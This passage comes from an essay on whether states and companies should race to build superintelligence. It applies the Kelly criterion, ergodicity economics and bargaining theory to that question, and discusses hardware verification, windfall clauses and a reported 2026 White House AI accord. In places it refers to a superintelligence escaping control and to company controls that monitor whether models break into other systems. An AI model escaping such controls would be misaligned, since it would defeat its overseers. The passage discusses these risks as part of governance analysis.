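The blogger Scott Alexander applied this reasoning to AI in *Kelly Bets on Civilization* (2023), responding to the argument that opponents of AI might repeat the mistake of the activists who held back nuclear power. Alexander agrees that technology is a great bet overall. Petrol, refrigerants and medicines have all caused harm, but a world that had never tried to invent them would be much worse, and civilisation could absorb the losses and keep inventing. But he argues that pursuing a technology that could destroy the world means betting 100%, which a sensible gambler never does, even when the odds are excellent.

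Taleb and colleagues warned that even tiny risks of ruin add up, and larger ones add up much faster. If civilisation develops 20 technologies that each carry a 5% risk of ruin, its chance of surviving all of them is 0.95^20, or about 36%.

But someone who values outcomes in proportion to their size would still accept all 20. If each technology doubles the value of civilisation, accepting all 20 multiplies the average value by about 376,000, after allowing for the 64% chance of ruin. The low chance of survival is a decisive objection only for someone who already cares more about civilisation surviving than about making it more valuable.

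The prospect of later technologies can still be a reason to refuse the present one. Suppose the world is worth 10, and a new technology would add 1 but carries a 5% risk of ruin. Accepting the risk has an expected value of 0.95 × 11 = 10.45, so a risk-neutral planner should accept. Now suppose that later, safer discoveries will add another 20 if the world avoids ruin, whether or not the planner accepts this technology. Accepting then has an expected value of 0.95 × 31 = 29.45, while refusing is worth 30, so the planner should refuse. Analysing the first technology alone would leave out the later gains, which are most of what ruin would destroy.

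That is a good reason for caution, but it comes from ordinary expected value with the future included, not from the Kelly criterion. It also depends on how later progress works. If later discoveries tripled the world's value at that point instead of adding a fixed 20, accepting would be worth 31.35 and refusing 30, so the planner should accept.

### Averages over time and averages over possible worlds

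Peters, a physicist at the London Mathematical Laboratory, offers a more ambitious defence of long-run thinking. He calls a quantity ergodic if its average over a long time equals its average over all possible outcomes. Wealth in his coin toss is not ergodic, because the average over outcomes grows while almost every player goes broke. He argues that economists have for centuries wrongly treated such quantities as ergodic, and that expected utility averages a person's fortunes "across a multiverse" when the person has only one life.

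He would have people maximise the growth rate of their wealth over time. This leads to the same choices as log utility when gains and losses multiply, and as linear utility when they add up. Caution then comes from a person's circumstances instead of their psychology. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, go further and claim that someone who maximises expected utility is certain to lose utility over time, unless their utility function happens to match the way their wealth grows.

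Humanity has only one history, and if it ends in extinction, nobody will benefit from the possible worlds in which the gamble succeeded. This makes the argument appealing for an AI race, but a time average requires a process that continues. Peters's method leads to log utility only if the gains and losses from a race would multiply through a long series of similar choices. If they would add up instead, it leads to risk neutrality. Anyone using his method to reject the race first has to show that its gains and losses would multiply this way.

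### How economists replied to Peters

Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility applies to a decision one person makes only once. It requires imagining outcomes that may never happen, as does any decision under uncertainty. For example, a family can insure its house against fire without believing that the house burns down in a parallel universe.

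They also give an example in which the growth rate is a terrible guide. A person with $10,000 chooses between two processes that each last three rounds. Process A divides wealth by 1,000 every round, which leaves less than a cent. Process B usually multiplies wealth by ten, but each round has a one-in-10,000 chance of dividing it by 10^200,000 instead. More than 99.9% of the time, B ends with $10 million. Virtually everyone would choose B, yet A has the higher average growth rate because the tiny chance of near-total loss pulls B's average so far down.

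This is a strong objection to ruling out every gamble with some chance of ruin, as an infinite penalty for ruin also requires. It is a weaker objection to refusing a race with a 15% risk of catastrophe, which is 1,500 times B's risk in each round. The example also concerns only money, and a person who loses all of it is still alive.

Toda (2023), in *'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience*, compares maximising growth with maximising CRRA utility on a standard investment problem. An investor divides money between a safe asset and a risky one whose average return is higher by m and whose volatility is σ. The share of wealth to put in the risky asset is m/σ² under the growth rule and m/(γσ²) under CRRA utility, so the two agree only when γ is 1. With an extra return of 5% and a volatility of 20%, the growth rule puts 125% of wealth into the risky asset, which requires borrowing, while an investor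 with γ = 2 puts in 62.5%.

Toda concedes that pointing out this mismatch won't persuade someone who rejects expected utility. His own objection is that Peters's approach has produced few testable predictions. He asks what it implies for a person who earns, saves and spends over three periods of life, a problem that economics students routinely solve.

In at least one test, reported in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2021), Meder and colleagues had the same people make 312 choices between gambles with fixed sums at stake and another 312 between gambles with fixed proportions of their wealth at stake. They chose roughly as if they had linear utility in the first case and log utility in the second, as Peters had predicted. Doctor and colleagues, who commented on an early version, were not convinced, because the experimenters paid out on only ten choices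 in each set and capped winnings at about $560, so wealth didn't multiply freely. The proportional gambles were also harder to work out, which could have made people more cautious.

The experiment is decent evidence that people adjust to the kind of gamble they face. It doesn't show how much extinction risk a government should accept, since no participant faced a loss they couldn't recover from. In *Self-fulfilling prophecies, quasi-non-ergodicity and wealth inequality*, Bouchaud and Farmer share some of Peters's concerns but don't accept his whole critique.

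### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson made the central objection to the Kelly criterion in his 1979 essay *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big* (Samuelson, 2011). He grants that over enough bets, someone who maximises growth will almost certainly end up richer than he will. But Samuelson bets to suit his own taste for risk, and he cares more about how far ahead or behind he might finish than about being almost certain to finish ahead. He thinks anyone who maximises expected utility should also care about the size of gains and losses. In *The backward art of investing money*, he adds that maximising growth is right only for people whose utility is logarithmic.

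The 60% bet illustrates his point. The table gives the best stake for gamblers with different CRRA utility functions and what each, starting with 1, would have after 100 bets. The typical result is the one with 60 wins.

| Risk aversion | Best stake | Typical wealth after 100 bets | Average wealth after 100 bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (γ = 0) | 100% | 0 | 83 million |
| γ = 0.5 | 38% | 1.1 | 1,650 |
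| Log utility (γ = 1) | 20% | 7.5 | 51 |
| γ = 2 | 10% | 4.5 | 7.4 |

The Kelly gambler has the best typical result, but each row is the right choice for a gambler with that level of risk aversion. A gambler with γ = 2 gives up some growth for protection against an unlucky run. The γ = 0.5 gambler accepts almost no typical growth for a chance of great wealth. The last row also shows that Peters and Adamou's claim is too broad, since the gambler with γ = 2 usually gets richer and so gains utility over time.

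Even over a long series of bets, these gamblers should still bet differently, and not all of them should plan for the typical result. *The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Samuelson and Steiner, 2025) explains why. As the series gets longer, unusual runs of luck become rarer, but their effects on final wealth become more extreme. A very risk-averse person's expected utility depends mainly on an unusually bad run, and a mildly risk-averse person's on an unusually good one. In the example, the gambler with γ = 2 bets exactly like a Kelly gambler who expects to win only 55% of the time, while the gambler with γ = 0.5 bets like one who expects to win 69%.

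In *Risk and Uncertainty*, Samuelson had also warned against relying on repetition. Someone who would refuse a particular bet at any level of wealth should not accept a hundred of them believing that the risks will cancel out, because the possible loss grows with the number of bets. The table supports the converse for CRRA utility. For example, a gambler with linear utility who would stake everything once should also stake everything a hundred times.

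The Kelly criterion therefore gives no independent reason to adopt log utility in the race gamble. A state that already has log utility will avoid any option that could leave it with nothing, but one with a different utility function can accept Kelly's mathematics and still race.

### The argument after FTX

The dispute gained practical importance in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had argued publicly for betting more than the Kelly criterion recommends, because he wanted to give his money away and thought the world's problems were so expensive that his second billion would do as much good as his first. For a one-time bet with a 10% chance of winning 10,000 times the stake, the Kelly criterion recommends that someone with $100,000 stake about $10,000. Bankman-Fried said he would probably stake $50,000.

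Constantin, in *Why Infinite Coin-Flipping is Bad*, thinks he was wrong even on his own terms, because the best projects get money first, so large donations do have diminishing returns. She also argues that the Kelly criterion can be justified without log utility, because over many bets it produces the best result in almost every possible future. All-in betting has a higher average only because of winning streaks whose probability shrinks towards zero. She thinks the dispute is about whether people want such improbable outcomes to control their decisions.

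It is reasonable to reject a strategy that relies on a vanishingly unlikely winning streak, and many people who dislike all-in betting probably have this in mind. But the objection applies poorly to a single race, in which a state with a 60% chance of victory will most likely win. Bankman-Fried's example was also a one-time bet, so the long-run argument doesn't show that he chose the wrong stake there, although it is a good criticism of running a company that way for years.

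The forum post *Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* takes the opposite view, arguing that anyone who chooses to maximise the growth rate has in effect adopted log utility, since they could equally have chosen another goal. A commenter replied that people who consistently bet far too much will almost certainly become poor, whatever they say their utility function is. Both are right, because the commenter is describing what will probably happen, while the post concerns how much improbable outcomes should count.

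The post is more useful on what counts as a person's whole wealth. In its example, a player wins an even-money bet 75% of the time, so the Kelly stake is half his wealth. Most young people have future earnings and relatives who would take them in, as well as savings. If those are worth 20% of the player's savings, the best stake rises from 50% to 60% of his savings. If they are worth as much as his savings, he should bet all his savings.

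A state that expects to survive defeat is in a similar position, because it holds part of what it values in reserve. Even under log utility, it can rationally risk its place in the world if the odds are good enough. But a shared catastrophe would also destroy those reserves, including the people who might have rebuilt. The Kelly criterion therefore allows a much greater risk of safe loss than of extinction.

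### What a race would need to share with a series of bets

The Kelly criterion would be a good guide only if the parties faced many similar gambles, carried their gains from each one into the next, and could limit how much they risked each time. They would also have to care more about the typical long-run result than about rare extremes.

Much of AI development before superintelligence has these features. A company can release a model to a few users, learn from its failures and use the income to build the next one. If a release goes badly, the company may lose money and customers but can usually try again. Here the Kelly criterion favours experiments small enough for the company to survive their failure, with larger stakes as the evidence improves, over either a ban or a rush.

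Launching a superintelligence that might escape control has few of these features. The stake can't be divided, and the people who lose can't play again. In Eden and colleagues' long-run setting, a CRRA investor would not give up any of the growth rate for a perfect forecast of how often good and bad periods will occur, because the investor already plans for the one frequency that matters most. But before a single launch, a reliable safety test could be worth far more than the delay it required.

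Winning the race might also end the series of risks. Supporters of racing could argue that a controlled superintelligence would protect humanity from later dangers, so the way repeated risks accumulate would be a reason to build it. Suppose building it now carries a 15% risk of ruin, and success would remove 19 other dangers of 5% each. Humanity would have an 85% chance of survival if it built superintelligence and a 38% chance if it never did.

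Launching AI at once loses its advantage if waiting makes AI safer quickly enough. If the risk from AI fell to 5% by the time humanity had survived two of the other dangers, waiting would give an 86% chance of survival, slightly better than launching at once. If humanity had to survive three of them first, waiting would give an 81% chance, and launching at once would be better.

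## What restraint risks if a promised share is not delivered

In the choice between a sure half of all resources and a bet for everything, the half was guaranteed, but no real agreement could guarantee it. A rival might keep building AI in secret, or build it safely and then refuse to share the proceeds. A country or company outside the agreement might cause the catastrophe that the parties gave up racing to avoid. The worst outcome of a settlement may therefore be no better than the worst outcome of racing, in which case the choice depends on how likely each option is to end badly.

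### How much risk of betrayal a settlement can bear

Take a state with log utility and an equally strong rival. Under a settlement it gets half of all resources, but only 1% if the rival breaches the agreement. If it races, it has an even chance of winning everything or keeping 1%. With b as the chance of a breach, the two options are worth

settlement: (1 − b) × log 0.5 + b × log 0.01 = −0.69 − 3.91b

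race: 0.5 × log 1 + 0.5 × log 0.01 = −2.30.

The settlement is better as long as b is below about 41%. A race has a 50% chance of leaving the state with 1%, but the limit on b is lower than 50% because winning a race would give the state twice as much as a settlement that holds.

Suppose racing also carries a 10% chance of catastrophe, which the state considers as bad as keeping one millionth of all resources. If winning and losing are equally likely in the other 90% of cases, racing is worth −3.45 and the limit rises to about 71%, so the state should sign even some treaties that will probably fail.

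The limit also depends on how well the state expects to do in a race.

| State's chance of winning if there is no catastrophe | Highest tolerable chance of breach, no catastrophe risk | Highest tolerable chance of breach, 10% catastrophe risk from racing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 76% | Any |
| 50% | 41% | 71% |
| 80% | 6% | 39% |

A front-runner needs a much more reliable agreement than a laggard does. If racing carries no risk of catastrophe, a state with an 80% chance of winning should accept an equal split only if it is at least 94% sure its rival will comply. With the 10% risk of catastrophe, a laggard should sign even if it is certain its rival will cheat, because it would probably end up with 1% in a race anyway, and the race might destroy everything.

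These limits assume that a breach is safe, which is optimistic because a rival racing in secret might well skip safety measures to avoid discovery. If a secret race carried the same 10% risk of catastrophe as an open one, the limit for equal rivals would fall from 71% to 57%. If every breach ended in catastrophe, it would fall to 21%.

Danger from a third party affects the choice only if restraint increases it. If an outsider is equally likely to cause a catastrophe whether or not the two parties race, both options are worse but their ranking stays the same, much as in Tan's cancellation effect. But a long pause might let a third country catch up, and a state that had built a controlled superintelligence might have been able to stop that country. If racing would remove the danger completely, it would be better than even a settlement that both parties kept, if that settlement left more than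 about a 21% chance of an outsider causing a catastrophe.

### Why a stronger party may not keep an old bargain

An agreement can fail even when everyone who signed it was sincere. The political scientist James Fearon explained why in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is destructive, so there is usually some bargain that both sides would prefer to fighting. But a side that is about to become much stronger can't bind itself to that bargain, because it will later be able to demand a better one. This commitment problem may lead the other side to fight while it still has a good chance of winning. Robert Powell, in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), traced several apparently different causes of war to the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power.

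A simple example shows how large a shift in power must be to break a bargain. Two equally strong states agree to split everything in half. Each would lose 10% of the total by fighting, so each can expect only 40% from a fight and prefers the split. If one state's chance of winning later rises to 55%, it can expect 45% from a fight and still keeps the bargain. If its chance rises to 95%, it can expect 85% and will insist on at least that much, leaving the other state at most 15%. If the other state is risk-neutral and sees this coming, it will fight now, while it can still expect 40%. The original bargain survives only if the stronger state's chance of winning stays below 60%.

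AI makes this problem unusually severe. A state that gained a decisive advantage within months could go from even odds to near-certain victory before the parties had time to renegotiate. It might also win with very few losses, and the stronger state keeps to the bargain because it wants to avoid the losses of fighting.

Risk aversion makes the problem less severe. A state with log utility values an even chance of getting everything or only 1% the same as a certain 10%. If it were sure to keep 15%, it should therefore stay in the agreement even if it expected its partner to break the terms later. But 15% was the most it could hope for in the example, and a partner that could win easily might leave it far less.

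The parties could also rely less on promises by exchanging sources of power in advance. A leading state can't yet hand over half of the wealth that AI will create in 20 years, but it could give its partner chips, a copy of its best model or a veto over how a joint project uses its AI. Each of these would reduce the shift in power. They would also help the partner to race if the agreement collapsed, so a leader would hesitate to provide them.

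### What a betrayed party could still keep

When rivals are equal, the chance of breach they can tolerate rises quickly with the share the betrayed party would keep. In this table, the loser of an open race still keeps 1%.

| Share left after a breach | Highest tolerable chance of breach, no catastrophe risk | Highest tolerable chance of breach, 10% catastrophe risk from racing |
|---|---|---|
| One millionth | 12% | 21% |
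| 0.1% | 26% | 44% |
| 1% | 41% | 71% |
| 2% | 50% | 86% |
| 5% | 70% | Any |
| 10% | Any | Any |

A state guaranteed a 10% share would have no reason to race at even odds, however little it trusted its rival. With the 10% risk of catastrophe included, a guaranteed share of just over 3% would be enough. Guaranteeing a modest minimum may therefore do more for a risk-averse state than promising a larger share.

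One such protection is the ability to retaliate, because a rival that tried to take everything would risk heavy losses. In Tan's formula for a nuclear first strike, if an attacker loses 1 unit of value by attacking and another 100 if the attack fails, cutting its chance of disarming its enemy from 80% to 10% raises the prize that would justify attacking from about 26 units to 910. A country with a nuclear force that could survive an attack might therefore keep its independence after a rival broke an AI agreement. That protection would end if the rival's AI could find and destroy the weapons, and it would be useless against an AI nobody controlled.

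A state could instead keep its own data centres, researchers and up-to-date models in reserve so that it could quickly resume the race. This would deter cheating, because a rival that cheated would gain only a short head start, but it would also make it easier for the state itself to cheat. If a settlement dismantled the reserves on both sides, secret projects would be harder to start but much more dangerous to the side that complied.

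### Catching a breach in time

Verification can make a breach less likely by increasing the chance of getting caught, and it can also reduce the harm a breach does. A betrayed state that discovers a secret project early enough to race at even odds is no worse off than if it had raced from the start. In the example without a catastrophe risk, a 50% chance of discovering the project that early raises the tolerable chance of breach from 41% to 58%, and a 90% chance raises it to 87%.

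Inspectors therefore don't have to make cheating impossible. In the earlier example, in which Aarne and Petrie treat defeat and catastrophe as equally bad, cheating was worthwhile only if a bloc had more than a 74% chance of winning. Inspectors would need to detect a secret project before it raised the cheating bloc's chance above that level.

Aarne and Petrie propose to do this partly with "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", which depend on the built-in chip processors mentioned earlier. Each processor would sit inside a tamper-resistant enclosure, and could both prove what its chip had done and guarantee what the chip would do in future. This could help with the commitment problem, because a government that nobody trusts to keep a promise might still persuade its rival if its chips could not run a forbidden training job.

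The rival would first have to trust the hardware. Existing security chips would be the quickest option, but companies designed most of them for commercial threats much milder than an attack by a hostile state. A state might also suspect a hidden weakness. Aarne and Petrie recall the long-standing suspicion that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards.

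A joint design, in which engineers from both sides justify every choice, would make such a weakness harder to hide. If the two blocs couldn't work together that closely, each could make its own processor to the same specification. Every chip would carry both processors and lock if their outputs differed. One bloc's backdoor would be useless unless the other had the same one. Both blocs would still need to trust the enclosure that protects the comparison. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting enclosures from different blocs inside one another.

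Production would also need policing. Among other checks, inspectors would take a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in 1,000, and examine them closely. If a manufacturer had compromised n devices, the chance that the sample included at least one would be

1 − 0.999^n.

The chance that the sample includes at least one compromised device is 63% if 1,000 are compromised and over 99% if 5,000 are, but only about 10% if 100 are. Sampling is therefore a strong check on anyone who needs thousands of chips to train a forbidden model, but a weak check on theft. A single compromised device might be enough to copy a powerful model out of the protected system, and the sample would have a 0.1% chance of including it. Aarne and Petrie would add other safeguards, including cameras in factories, tamper-evident packaging and random allocation of chips to customers, which would mean a cheat couldn't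 count on receiving the compromised ones.

A state could also avoid the protected chips by making ordinary ones in secret or stockpiling old ones. The agreement would need a registry of chip factories and data centres, and intelligence agencies would have to search for violations, as they do with nuclear weapons. Aarne and Petrie expect small amounts of computing power to go unregistered but think the system could still govern the most powerful models. Whether it could depends on those models continuing to need enormous numbers of chips.

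They believe a basic version could grow fairly quickly, but very high assurance would take longer. A settlement in the next few years would therefore have to rely mostly on ordinary inspections and espionage. Even perfect detection would help only if states responded to it, and Aarne and Petrie assume that states can deter detectable cheating by threatening retaliation. That assumption is reasonable early in a race. Near the end, when Tan expects verification itself to prompt a sprint, a state that cheated might finish before anyone could respond.

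### Sharing the prize with the loser

Tan's remedy for that sprint is to give the follower a share of the prize. He calculates the share, S*, at which two competing states would wait as long as a planner who cared about both of them:

S* = (1 − π)D / (I + 2(1 − π)D).

In the earlier example, where π is 80%, D is 100 and I is 1, the share the follower must get, S*, is about 48.8%. This share rises with the harm from a catastrophe, from 40% when the harm is 10 to 49.9% when it is 1,000. The follower must get almost as much as the leader because even a small advantage from leading gives both states a reason to deploy too soon. A share of about 44% was enough to remove that reason when the prize was worth 10, but a prize of 50 would require almost 49%.

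Tan would rather set the share too high than too low, reasoning that the benefits lost to delay are "recoverable and finite" while a catastrophe is neither. But people who die waiting for better medicine can't recover what they lose, as Bostrom would point out. Tan's preference is therefore sensible only if we also assume that a short delay greatly reduces the danger.

The share in Tan's formula is what the follower can actually expect to receive. If the treaty promises an equal split, the expected share reaches 48.8% only if the states are about 98% sure that the winner will deliver the promised half. The commitment problem makes such confidence hard to achieve, because the winner must deliver just after gaining a decisive advantage.

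For companies, Tan points to windfall clauses, which Bova and colleagues studied in their extension of the older racing model. A company that signed this kind of pledge would owe money only if it made extraordinary profits, so signing would cost little at first. Bova and colleagues suggest that the pledge take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no company gives away its profits while its rivals keep theirs. They also find that joining benefits companies most when the race is most dangerous, and that companies would rarely want to withdraw after learning who was ahead.

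These results are encouraging about whether companies would sign and stay signed up during the race, but they don't establish that the winner would pay afterwards. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a company with a windfall might have the power to disrupt legal proceedings and break its pledge. In the earlier example, a pledge to donate half the profits made two companies willing to pause if the other did too. The pledge has this effect only if they think the winner is at least 77% likely to honour it.

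A court could probably enforce a windfall clause against a company that was merely very rich, especially if a government could seize its data centres. Enforcing one against a government with superintelligence would be much harder. Since donations under the clause go to good causes, a losing state might also receive nothing even if the winner paid in full.

### The White House accord of September 2026

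The most prominent American agreement on AI safety so far contains few of these protections. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), which quotes the document at length, each company agreed to four layers of controls and audits:

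- internal controls that monitor what its models can do, whether they behave as intended and whether they break into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any problems
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of the controls
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and oversees repairs.

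The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their safety standards. The signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" later, but set no date.

The published terms contain no penalty for a company that ignores them. The White House announced no enforcement mechanisms, Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". He also suggested that a committee of about ten people would watch over the effort and promised to appoint someone to oversee the agreement (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). This kind of oversight could embarrass a company that broke its word, but embarrassment would harm it far less than losing a race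 for superintelligence.

The terms also set no limit on the computing power a company may use, the capabilities of its models or, as Gan noted, the speed of development. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the message as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Amodei, who had called for a slowdown earlier that month, said after the meeting that everyone needed to work together to "win safely".

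The accord's reported terms also don't guarantee any company or the public a share of profits, computing power or control over future AI. A company that kept every commitment would still get nothing from a rival that finished first. In that sense the accord isn't a settlement, and it doesn't change Tan's incentive to deploy first. Duball quotes a similar criticism from Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who called for legal liability, regulation and changes to the "race dynamics" behind unsafe decisions.

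The audits could still be useful, because an outside evaluator might find a dangerous flaw that a company had missed or chosen to overlook. Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI ignored concerns its staff had raised about the security of its models months before a hack of the AI company Hugging Face. If that report is right, the accord's internal controls will need outside checks to be worth much. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies have now agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have set dates in January for control standards and board reviews.

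But these audits are a poor substitute for verification between rivals. Each company chooses its own auditor, whose reports go to a committee of the company's board, and the reported terms don't require the company to show them to competitors or foreign governments. A company considering a slowdown would therefore learn little about whether the others were slowing down too. China would learn even less, because no Chinese company signed and Beijing has no role in the inspections.
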